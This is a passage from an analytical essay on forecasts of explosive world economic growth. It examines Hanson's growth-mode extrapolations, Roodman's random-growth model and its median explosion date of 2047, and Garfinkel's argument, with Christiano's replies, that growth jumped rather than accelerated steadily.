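By March 2000, Hanson had added the CES formula and was writing about doubling times of weeks. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) claimed a speed-up of more than a hundred times only for the last two modes, because the earliest speed-up was about tenfold. He was still using Deevey's prehistoric populations, and in the tables that Finney copied from that version, the CES fit had four modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000, 130,000, 908 and 6.3 years.

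In April Hanson replaced the prehistoric data. This merged the two slow modes into one and removed the tenfold jump. His new abstract also counted animal brains as an earlier mode, so every speed-up was again more than a hundredfold. He had a reason to replace Deevey's figures, which were forty years old, but if the tenfold jump had stayed in the sample, one of the three forecasts would have been about 31 weeks instead of about two. Much of the regularity therefore depends on the least certain data in the series.

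The later version from 2000 is more cautious about whether a new mode will come, but just as extreme about its speed. According to its abstract, the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time Hanson puts in days, not years. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* quotes its summary, in which the world economy "could see" a dramatic change within a century, where the May version had "will likely see".

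Hanson restated the forecast for a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) and again in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*.

| Version | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000, CES fit | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within the next century |
| Later in 2000 | roughly two weeks or less | within the next century |
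| 2006 essay | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |
| 2008 article | a week to a month | already overdue, or about 2075 |
| Later blog post | a month or less | within a century or so |

The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum uses simpler numbers: doubling times of 900 years for farming and 15 for industry, and speed-ups of 250 and 60 times. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a next doubling time of about three weeks to three months, but the article forecasts a week to a month. Dividing the older figure of 6.3 years instead gives nine days to five and a half weeks, which is close to the printed range. The forecast date is also inconsistent with a 15-year doubling time. Hanson counts ten industrial doublings so far and expects a transition by around 2075 if industry, like brain growth, goes through sixteen, but six more doublings of 15 years each would last until nearly 2100.

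The article also argues that machine intelligence is the most likely cause of the next growth mode. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so Hanson argues that only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could speed up the whole economy so much. This argument is separate from the curve-fitting, whose estimates don't depend on what causes the next mode. Hanson later complained on his blog that the published opening was too bold. It said he expected a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while his draft had said only that one just as dramatic "may" follow.

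### How much two or three transitions can support

The sample is even thinner than the tables suggest. Only two of the speed-ups are changes in the growth of output, because the third compares human populations with animal brains. The hunting mode rests on two population estimates for nearly two million years, and the anthropologists who supplied the first of them, working from genetic evidence, concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth. Hunting's 8.9 doublings are simply the length of the period divided by the doubling time, so the count would change if the series began at another date. As for farming, De Long's figures descend from McEvedy and Jones, so a constant-growth farming mode partly reflects their own assumption of steady growth. (Whether growth really moved in jumps, or accelerated smoothly, is a wider dispute.)

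Hanson tried to test the sequence on prehistory. Some archaeologists believed that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would be a transition that the model lacks. *Testing My Growth Model* cites newer finds against this view, including evidence of stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds weaken the case for a sudden revolution. But Hanson now says growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, while the CES fit placed most of the same transition within a few thousand years. Evidence of a long, gradual build-up therefore counts against that fit.

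More fundamentally, the model has no equation for how new modes arise. It describes three modes and the transitions between them, and it predicts a fourth by assuming that the next transition will resemble the others. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, though he accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either would explain why the faster modes came late, but not why the thresholds should be about eight doublings apart, or why each new mode should be a hundred times faster rather than three.

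If both regularities held indefinitely, output would become infinite at a finite date, which is the feature Hanson criticised in the hyperbola. The first new mode, with eight doublings of 2.3 weeks each, would last about 18 weeks. The second, 150 times faster, would last less than a day and the third only minutes, so output would become infinite within 19 weeks of the first mode's start. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects to constant speed-ups for this reason and proposes that they shrink from 250 to 60 to 15, which would make the next doubling time one year. Two past speed-ups are too few to distinguish a shrinking series from random draws around a constant, and the choice between them changes the forecast of the next doubling time by a factor of between 4 and 17 if industry's doubling time is 15 years.

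Hanson answers that people can consider the possibility of one more growth mode without believing in an infinite series of them. He accepts that the economy may already be near a fundamental limit on how fast it can grow, in which case no faster mode is possible. If one arrives, he expects it to run into physical limits within a few decades at most, since even a mode that doubled output every two years for twenty doublings would end after forty years. This addresses the objection to an infinite series, but does not explain how the next mode could be so fast. For output of every kind to double in two weeks, factories and power stations would have to produce their own equivalents in about that time, and Hanson admits it is hard to see in much detail how an economy could do this.

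Hanson's example is computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Hardware may be a better guide than the curve-fitting, because Hanson also noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy still took around a century to double. If the fastest-growing part of the old economy gives an early sign of the next mode's speed, hardware suggests a doubling time of one to two years. Growth would still be explosive, at 40% to 100% a year, but the doubling time would be more than twenty times longer than the forecast of 2.3 weeks.

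Hanson does not claim that the pattern must continue. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that it would be foolish to be confident that every past pattern will hold, but also foolish to ignore the few there are. In the 2000 paper he argues that a similar forecast made before the farming or industrial transitions would have sounded just as fantastic. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the forecast only because it is strange, but it doesn't help in choosing between two weeks and two years, or between 2032 and 2162.

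## Roodman's random-growth model of world output

Hanson's exponentials and the 1960 hyperbola are fixed curves, so they leave out random shocks to output such as the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the world wars. In 2020 Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a model that treats recorded history as one of many histories that could have happened. He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In his preferred fit, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is almost zero.

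### Shocks that compound

Kremer's regression treated whatever its equation didn't explain as random error. This is a mistake when growth depends on the size of the economy, because a shock changes that size and therefore all later growth. In an imaginary economy, the percentage growth per generation is half of output, so an output of 100 grows by 50%. The table shows what happens if a shock doubles or halves this economy's initial output.

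| | Start | 1 generation | 2 generations | 3 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 8,400 |
| No shock | 100 | 150 | 263 | 607 |
| Bad luck | 50 | 63 | 82 | 116 |

After three generations, the lucky economy is 14 times as large as it would have been without the shock, while the unlucky one is still about a fifth of the size. The possible outcomes have a long upper tail and get more lopsided as the interval lengthens. An ordinary regression attaches the same kind of symmetric error to every interval, whether five years or five thousand. Roodman shows that this is internally inconsistent, because applying the regression's equation for five-year growth twice does not give its equation for ten-year growth.

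To see how much this matters, he simulated many histories with a known scale effect of 0.552 and estimated it from each one by both methods. The regression's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were slightly too high on average. With his own method, the standard deviation was 0.050 and the bias was close to zero. The comparison favours his method because his own model generated the histories, but it suggests that Kremer's standard errors would be hard to trust if growth followed his model.

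### The equation

The model describes how output, Y, changes over a very short step of time, dt:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + kY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW

- sY^(1+B) is reinvestment, which follows the same rule as the 1960 equation, with s and B defined as before.
- kY is a steady percentage gain or loss that does not depend on the size of the economy. A negative k is depreciation.
- σY^(1+B/2) dW is the random shock. Each dW is a fresh draw from a bell curve, independent of everything that happened before, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks.

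Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, which has an expected value of sY^B + k and annual shocks with a standard deviation of about σY^(B/2). Shocks therefore get larger, even in percentage terms, as the economy grows. Roodman chose the shocks' exponent because it makes the equation solvable, not because of historical evidence, and he warns that this restriction may misstate how random economic history has been.

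Roodman's model seems to badly overstate the present volatility of economic growth. His preferred estimates imply that the standard deviation of annual growth was about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and about 10 points in 2019. At the 2019 level, world output would fall in roughly one year out of four. In his own data, annual growth between 1950 and 2019 ranged from −0.7% to 7.3%, and output fell only once. Overstating volatility makes the model hard to refute, because a long stretch of disappointing growth can be explained as bad luck.

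The equation becomes manageable after a change of variable. If X = Y^(−B), then

dX = −(kBX + c) dt + σB√X dW

where c = Bs − σ²B(B+1)/2. X shrinks as output grows, and it reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without shocks or depreciation, X would follow the straight line behind the 1960 doomsday date. With shocks it wobbles on the way down, and the forecaster has to work out when a wobbling quantity will first hit zero. The mathematician William Feller solved that problem in 1951, and financial economists later applied the same process to asset prices.

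Feller's solution gives the exact probability distribution of output at any later date, given its starting level. Roodman could therefore find the values of s, B, k and σ that make the recorded changes between successive observations most probable. Because the most ancient observations are so uncertain, he gave them about a third as much weight as the modern ones.

### Why steady growth needs a special assumption

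The equation allows for explosion but does not require it. The estimate of B could have been zero, which would mean exponential growth, or negative. Roodman argues that explosive growth is the normal case in economics and that a model of steady growth needs special justification, though a reader might assume the opposite.

In the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, an economy produces output from labour, capital, skills and technology. It reinvests some of its output in capital and skills, but labour and technology grow at rates that the modeller fixes in advance, and these determine the economy's long-run growth rate. Solow therefore built steady growth into the model. He did so because growth in industrial countries had been fairly steady, and he joked about theories in which output would pass "any stated bound before Christmas".

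Suppose instead that output feeds back into every input. In Roodman's whiteboard example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Each generation, every input rises by the amount of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, much as adding a second copy of the world economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again. The table continues the example for one more generation and includes a version in which technology never improves.

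| Generation | Each input | Output | Output with technology fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. With technology fixed, it only doubles each time.

The general version of the model includes depreciation and lets the level of technology affect how much each dollar of investment achieves. Roodman shows that zero growth is unstable in this system for any plausible parameters. He simulated two Stone Age economies whose starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by a third of one percent. One decayed, while the other barely changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800.

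Growth at a constant positive rate is even harder to get. In the one-variable equation, the growth rate sY^B + k stays constant as Y rises only if B is exactly zero. With several inputs, the forces that speed up and slow down growth must cancel exactly, and nothing in the model pushes them towards that balance.

This holds even if ideas get much harder to find. In Roodman's illustration, fixed natural resources account for a tenth of production. The explosion would stop only if each doubling of technology cut the progress from a given amount of research spending by a factor of more than 500. Roodman applied a method from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to American data for 1930–2015 and estimated a factor of about eight.

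The argument's weak point is its premise that every input responds to output. Population used to grow with output, but richer people now have fewer children. Roodman allows for this with a term that shifts investment from the number of children to their education as technology advances. The simulated economy still explodes, but he calls the size of the term arbitrary, and his model lets education accumulate without limit. His algebra also shows that steady growth can be stable if some important inputs, especially technology, grow at a rate set outside the model. The argument therefore shows that steady growth needs an explanation, but the modern economy may have one.

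The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the ultimate source of steady growth in income. Roodman replies that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but a version based on the number of researchers rather than total population could still be consistent with it.

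Roodman uses the same mathematics to justify using a single variable. As a system with many inputs nears its explosion, all the inputs surge together, so one equation with one B becomes a good approximation. This justification is weaker for the slow millennia beforehand, when the Malthusian balance between population and income mattered most, because a one-variable model cannot represent that balance.

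### Four samples and their dates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of his GWP series. Each version starts in either one million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 it includes data for either every year or roughly one year in ten.

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error) | Chance of no explosion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
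| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10^−139 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10^−154 |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10^−70 |

Under the preferred estimate, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, because 3.5 raised to the power 0.55 is about 2. Kremer's B for population was about 1. Roodman also infers from his estimate that a given amount of spending on innovation has produced roughly the same amount of progress throughout the last 12,000 years. Ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, as the American data suggest, but he sees no clear trend over the longer period.

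The simple hyperbolic formula gives a date close to 2047. The fitted equation puts growth in 2019 at about 7%, roughly double the actual rate, so output would become infinite 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or about 26, years later. Random shocks delay the median a little. Earlier milestones are more meaningful than the date of infinite output. On a smooth curve heading for 2047, output reaches ten times its 2019 level in about 2039, and growth becomes explosive, at over 30% a year, in about 2041.

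The standard error of eight years reflects only the uncertainty in the estimates, and chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the preferred estimates were exactly right, output would explode between 2039 and 2059 in about nine in ten simulations starting from 2019.

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because the older figures are very conjectural and because language may have changed how technology spreads. Ideas about making handaxes may have travelled no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. The model also has trouble with the distant past when fitted to the two longer series. According to the fit with annual data, an economy starting at the level of one million BCE had a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulations took off. Roodman has no doubt that the model is incomplete. He suggests that either it is substantially incomplete or humanity was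 very lucky, which would be less surprising because only lucky histories would have anyone to write about them.

Roodman's other choice, to use one observation per decade after 1950 instead of every year, has a larger effect on the date. Using every year delays the median by 19 years in the longer series and by 26 in the shorter one. He says he mildly prefers the ten-year spacing because annual data contain booms and slumps that partly reverse themselves, which would lead the model to underestimate how strongly growth tends to rise with size. This concern is reasonable, but the choice discards 62 of 97 observations, all from the period with the best data. For a reader unsure which spacing is right, the model's median falls somewhere between the 2040s and the 2070s.

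### How the date responds to other data

To test the effect of errors in the ancient data, Roodman scaled the figures down and then up, by a factor of about 2.7 for 10,000 BCE and by steadily less for later dates. The lower figures gave a B of 0.49 and a median date of 2050, and the higher ones gave 0.62 and 2043. A general overestimate or underestimate of ancient output therefore makes little difference to the result. But the test moves all the old figures in the same direction, so it does not cover errors in the timing of ancient growth, which the large disagreement about population in 5000 BCE suggests are possible.

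He also tried De Long's output series, which ends in 2000. For a fair comparison he cut his own series off in the same year:

| Series | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| De Long, to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Roodman, to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Roodman, to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Changing the source makes the date nine years earlier. The median date in De Long's version has already passed. The last two rows are a more informative comparison, because adding only the observations for 2010 and 2019 makes the date 16 years later.

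*How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a post about transformative AI (TAI) written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, charts the dates that the model would have given at different times. For most of the 20th century, it would have given dates in the first half of the 21st century, but in the last few decades the date has kept receding. The post compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Its author still thinks the model is useful for rebutting the claim that a sudden acceleration would be unprecedented, but would not use it to predict when an acceleration will come.

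### Where the model fits badly

The model describes the past with some success. A statistical test rejects a single exponential growth rate in all four samples. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting from 10,000 BCE.

Both results are weaker than they sound. Almost nobody believes that one exponential rate has held for 12,000 years, so rejecting it does not test models like Hanson's, in which the rate changes a few times. The simulated histories also vary enormously, with some taking off by 3000 BCE and others not by 5000 CE. The model was fitted to the actual series, so one would expect that series to lie near the middle of the simulated range.

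Roodman applied a stricter test to each step in the record. Given the level of output at one observation, the model gives a probability distribution for the next, and the actual value falls at some percentile of it. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they should be independent, so that a high one does not make another high one more likely. Both samples with annual data fail both tests. The preferred sample passes the test for even spread, though Roodman notes that this may be only because it has fewer observations. It fails the test for independence, because independent percentiles would show so much correlation only 0.7% of the time.

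A version of the test that uses only earlier data to predict each observation shows why. Roodman fitted the model to the record up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of their predictions, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier industrial growth. If the model were correct, three given observations in a row would all land above the 90th percentile only about once in a thousand tries. Since 1960, growth has been persistently slower than the model predicted from earlier data.

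Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model can explain. These two episodes matter most for a forecast. The model may still get the average relationship between size and growth about right, even though it underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution and overpredicts it over the last sixty years. But its errors persist for long periods, so there is little reason to expect growth to catch up with the model's predictions by 2047.

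### Population and income per person

Roodman fitted the same equation to three other series, again starting in 10,000 BCE and using one observation per decade after 1950. He used France to represent income at the economic frontier because it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has good records of wages and prices from the 13th century.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error) |
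|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
| French output per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) |

The population estimate is about half of Kremer's, which shows how much the statistical method matters. The predicted date for population is more than a century later than the one for output, because the model has to fit the fall in fertility since the 1960s.

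The model fits income per person poorly. Incomes hardly rose for thousands of years and then shot up within a few centuries, so the estimated B is very high. When Roodman ran simulations of the fitted equations from the income levels of 10,000 BCE, the median simulation exploded before 6600 BCE for both the world and France. He had warned that the equation suits these series less well, because people reinvest total output, not output per person.

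The forecast for the world has also been too high so far. On a smooth curve towards 2028 with a B of 1.7, output per person would have risen by about 90% between 2019 and 2025. It actually rose by about 10%, according to the World Bank text in NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*.

### Growth since 2019

The data behind the preferred fit end in 2019, so the years since then provide a short test of the model. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) puts world growth at −2.7% in 2020, 6.6% in 2021, 3.8% in 2022, 3.5% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024. Hou (2026), in *IMF: Global growth lowered to 3.1%*, gives the fund's latest figures as 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026.

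Together these rates make output 23% higher in 2026 than in 2019. At market exchange rates, which give less weight to poorer countries, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) implies a rise of 19%. On the model's median path, output would have grown by about two-thirds over the same seven years.

The shortfall is large but does not refute the model. The model's random shocks are so large that about one in six of its simulated histories would have grown this slowly or more slowly. Those shocks are also meant to include events like a pandemic. But most of the shortfall comes from ordinary years. Apart from the slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021, annual growth has stayed between 3.1% and 3.8%, and nothing in particular kept it below the rates that the equation predicts.

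Restarting the preferred equation from the 2026 level of output, without refitting it, moves the median date from 2047 to about 2051. Refitting would probably delay it further, because the new observations would lower the estimated strength of the acceleration.

### A probability of one in 10^69

The preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output will never explode. This near-certainty of an explosion comes from how few futures the equation allows. Output in the model must eventually either explode or dwindle away. It dwindles only if depreciation outweighs reinvestment, and on the preferred estimates that happens only when world output is below about $69 million a year. To avoid an explosion, the economy of 2019 would need a run of shocks bad enough to shrink it roughly a millionfold. The model gives zero probability to growth at 3% a year forever, and to growth that fades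 gently to zero at a high level of income.

Even within the model, the probability is poorly estimated because it depends on the depreciation rate, and the estimate of that rate is smaller than its standard error. If depreciation were two standard errors higher, with the other estimates unchanged, the probability would be about 10^−47. With no depreciation, it would be zero.

The chance that the equation is wrong, or will stop applying, is far larger than any of these numbers. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will stop following the equation before the explosion should allow up to a one-in-ten chance of no explosion, whatever the exponent in Roodman's table. Given the tests of fit, one in ten looks low. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable. It did not, because he made the path of output random but kept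 the equation fixed.

### What the infinity means

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He follows Johansen and Sornette in reading an infinity as a sign that the model has left the conditions in which it works, because a once-negligible factor that it omits has become important. He suggests three possible factors.

One limitation of Roodman's equation is that it ignores delay. It treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to build and adopt. Delays rule out infinite output but not an enormous increase, and Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible way for one to happen.

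The model also leaves out human choice. It fixes the shares of output that go into each input, although people would surely change how much they save, consume and invest if growth reached 50% a year. This assumption matters little in an economy that stabilizes, but it is hard to defend in one that is changing radically.

The last is the physical world, since production needs energy and materials. Roodman added natural resources to his earlier simulation of an economy with several inputs. The resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year but shrink as output rises. Their slow build-up at first helps growth, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than it did without them. The surge in output then uses up the resources faster than they can recover, and output crashes to zero.

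He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, not least because people would react before the end. He uses it to answer those who dismiss the whole class of models because infinite output is impossible. A model that includes a resource that growth destroys can have the same accelerating past without ever reaching infinity. But the simulation also weakens the forecast of 2047, because it shows that two models with similar histories can have opposite futures. Researchers cannot tell from the record up to 2019 which model is closer to the truth, because the resource constraint has little effect until the takeoff is under way.

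Roodman therefore treats the infinity as evidence of instability, not as a forecast of when growth will become infinite. In his view, a system whose growth rises with its size tends to move away from any steady path, and could spike, collapse, or do both in turn. He presents the result as a challenge to the view that growth will settle at 2.5% or less, but does not propose the model as a replacement for that view.

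## Garfinkel's case that growth jumped rather than steadily accelerated

A single growth rate for all of history was an easy alternative for Roodman's model to beat. A stronger alternative is that the growth rate stayed roughly steady for long periods and jumped between them. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that this fits the historical record at least as well as Roodman's model does. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as an informal write-up of a hobby project, and Roodman and others replied at length in the comments.

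Garfinkel disputes a claim he finds in Kremer, that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Everyone in the debate agrees that growth rose sharply around the industrial revolution, but they disagree about whether that rise continued an older trend, so the evidence from before it matters most. Garfinkel argues that the figures for the period before about 1500 are too poor to reveal a trend. He thinks archaeological evidence points instead to separate bursts of growth as farming took hold in different regions, and that the average growth rate may have been roughly constant from then until industrialization approached. If so, a few jumps explain the record as well as a smooth curve does.

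### Population growth before 1700

As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. He tested the series anyway by fitting the hyperbolic rule and estimating B. He started in 10,000 BCE and added one observation at a time to see when B became clearly positive.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All intervals count equally, data to 1700 | B between about −0.2 and 0.5 |
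| The same, with later data added | B not clearly above 0 until about 1750 |
| Long intervals count for more | B clearly above 0 for most end dates, but below 1 |
| The same, without 10,000–5000 BCE | B not clearly above 0 until roughly the industrial revolution |
| Exponential against a hyperbola with B = 1, from 5000 BCE until a century or two before industry | Exponential fits better |
| The same comparison, from 10,000 BCE | Both fit about equally badly |

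Estimates of B from the full record are positive, but Garfinkel points out that a single jump in the growth rate would produce the same result. If population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2% a year, the regression would still give a positive B.

These results are strong evidence against Kremer's value of 1, but much weaker evidence against Roodman's 0.56 for population, because Garfinkel's range extends almost to 0.56. Garfinkel concludes little from them either way, because he regards many of the data points as close to "armchair guesses".

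Most of the apparent acceleration in growth before industrialization depends on one number, the population estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's data, average population growth over long periods about doubles after that year, from 0.037% to 0.073% a year. If the population in the year 1 was actually 1.5 times his estimate, the two averages become 0.041% and 0.048%. If it was smaller than his estimate by the same factor, the growth rate tripled. Both errors are well within the HYDE team's range of ±75% for that year.

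In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano provisionally accepts this point, but he would still rather compare growth between widely spaced dates than run a regression on the growth rates of successive intervals. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would imply 13,000-fold growth, which is far beyond any estimate. But if it only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which Christiano finds much more plausible. (Kremer's figures imply about 42-fold growth over those 10,000 years.) Garfinkel replies that even a real difference between two long periods might be noise, because one unusually good millennium could produce it.

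### Radiocarbon dates and separate farming booms

Radiocarbon dating provides evidence about past populations that does not depend on McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists collect dated charcoal, bones and other remains from a region and count how many belong to each period, taking more remains as a sign of more people. They also correct for the tendency of older remains to disappear. Garfinkel did not analyze these data statistically himself, but relied on the graphs and summary figures in published papers.

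Most of the graphs showed a large, concentrated burst of population growth, which the papers often attributed to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many of them, population then levelled off or fell. Averaged over the few thousand years around a burst, the growth rate was about the same as the usual estimates of the world's rate between the years 1 and 1500. If some early farming populations grew as fast as medieval ones, the growth rate did not have to rise steadily in between.

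Europe has some of the best evidence of this kind. A team led by Stephen Shennan of University College London assembled more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates from 12 subregions and found large swings in population after farming arrived (Earth Magazine, *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*). Roe and Hinz (2024) note in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* that archaeologists do not yet know whether such booms and busts are intrinsic to early farming or depend on other conditions.

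Roodman called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of the essay and agreed that accelerations may be best seen as episodes. The regional evidence also makes world totals harder to interpret, because if regions jump at different dates, the world's growth rate rises gradually even though no region's does.

Christiano doubts that radiocarbon counts can track population growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also objects that the papers tie the bursts to different events in different places. When he simulated smooth acceleration with random shocks, individual runs looked much like the regional graphs, and two exponential curves joined together fitted them well even though the simulation had no built-in jump. Garfinkel answers that the papers usually name the same trigger, intensive farming. But he admits that researchers might be choosing its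 date by looking at when growth took off, and he thinks there is about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this dispute.

Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, estimate that growth in human activity in Colombia jumped about 13-fold around 1600 BCE, with a 95% range of 8- to 22-fold. By then, people there had been managing plants for some 8,000 years and making pottery for about 3,000. The earliest dated goldwork and raised fields come from within a few centuries of the jump. The date and the long delay fit Garfinkel's picture of separate regional accelerations, but not the simplest version of it, in which growth jumps as soon as people begin to cultivate plants.

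The Colombian result is weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it appears from the 13-fold figure. The team fitted a model in which one exponential growth rate replaces another at a single date, and fitting such a model will produce a break even if population growth accelerated smoothly. Climate also affected the counts, and less frequent El Niño events were associated with a 58% reduction in activity. Fajardo and colleagues propose an explanation that combines the two sides of the debate. They suggest that innovation depends on how many people exchange ideas, much as in Kremer's theory, but becomes self-sustaining only once that number passes a threshold.

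The better data on premodern incomes, such as the series for English productivity since 1250, cover too little of the world and too short a period to fill the gap in the record between the start of farming and the start of industrialization.

### Did industry change the rules?

Garfinkel leans towards the view that growth went through what he calls a phase transition, in which the industrial revolution removed a barrier to growth or created a new feedback loop. He reads most prominent economic historians as holding some version of this view. Robert Allen's version begins with a trade boom that raised English wages. High wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour, and the resulting technology turned a temporary boom into lasting growth that spread to other countries.

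One of Garfinkel's main reasons for doubting Kremer is the location of the industrial revolution. China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians typically think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. Institutions can also matter more than population size. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history. Garfinkel suggests that barriers which now hold back some countries may once have held back all of them.

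He also thinks growth had different sources before industrialization. In the history of China he relies on, much of the growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, land reclamation and wider markets, and less from better machines. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. This limited how much energy each person could use until fossil fuels replaced plants.

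Some of this is consistent with Kremer's theory, which concerns the total number of people who can share ideas and so does not predict which country will industrialise first. Roodman adds that economists' "technology" includes institutions and culture, and that a larger population may try out more of both. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate in the way inventions do. As a deliberately unfair test of the theory, he imagines the world of 10,000 BCE with today's population. If new ideas are even slightly easier to find at low levels of technology, the hunter-gatherers' economy should soon grow faster than the modern one.

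Christiano accepts that farming could have caused a jump in growth, because food production can grow quickly from a small base until it overtakes foraging. He is less convinced that industry did. Garfinkel lists many ways industrial societies differ from earlier ones, from energy and transport to education and finance. If these factors all affect growth and change at different times, growth should speed up gradually. Garfinkel replies that the factors are not independent, since a change in one can set off changes in others, and that they did change within the same few centuries.

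Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about what counts as noise. On a scale of ten thousand years, Christiano sees little difference between industrialising in 1700 and in 2200, and he expects that China would have industrialised eventually. Garfinkel cites estimates in which Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. He attributes much of the population growth in both China and Europe after 1500 to crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes. The arrival of these crops was a one-off event, so the centuries just before industrialisation are a poor test of any underlying trend.

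### Two curves through the same points

An imaginary economy shows why sparse data can fit both views. The smooth curve below is a hyperbola with B equal to 1 that reaches infinity in the year 2000. The stepwise curve doubles every 800 years until 1500 and every 180 years afterwards.

| Year | Recorded output | Smooth curve | Stepwise curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 1000 | 220 | 200 | 238 |
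| 1500 | 370 | 400 | 367 |
| 1750 | 900 | 800 | 961 |
| 1875 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,554 |
| 1975 (forecast) | – | 8,000 | 2,280 |

The smooth curve stays within about 11% of the recorded values, and the stepwise curve within about 8%. The two curves stay within about 20% of each other from year 0 to 1875, so more observations would not help much to tell them apart unless they were accurate to within a few percent. But the curves' forecasts for 1975 differ by a factor of 3.5, and by 2000 the smooth curve is infinite while the stepwise curve is at about 2,500.

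The stepwise curve has a slightly smaller maximum error, but it also has more freedom to fit the data. It has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two growth rates and a date for the jump), while the smooth curve has two, or three if B can vary. Christiano argues that this extra freedom should lower a model's prior probability, which is the probability assigned to it before anyone looks at the data.

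Suppose the two types of model start out equally plausible and each adjustable number can take ten equally likely values. A smooth model with two adjustable numbers has 100 versions, each with 1% of that model's prior probability, while a stepwise model with four has 10,000 versions, each with 0.01%. If only one version of each fits, the data must be 100 times as probable under the stepwise version for the two models to end up equally plausible. In practice, many versions with similar values fit almost equally well, so the penalty for extra numbers is usually smaller. A modeller can also reduce it by drawing each new growth rate from a common distribution, as Hanson does when he forecasts the next growth mode.

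Christiano also thinks that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, because growth kept rising for centuries instead of jumping once. Garfinkel answers that a worldwide transition would be messy, and that there is no reason to expect it to look like the sum of two exponentials. This is plausible, but it makes the jump theory harder to test, because a jump that takes several centuries looks much like acceleration. Garfinkel calls Christiano's argument about priors fair, but gives at least as much weight to historians' accounts and to the differences between preindustrial and industrial economies. He concludes that the two views are at least comparably plausible.

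### What counts as a better fit

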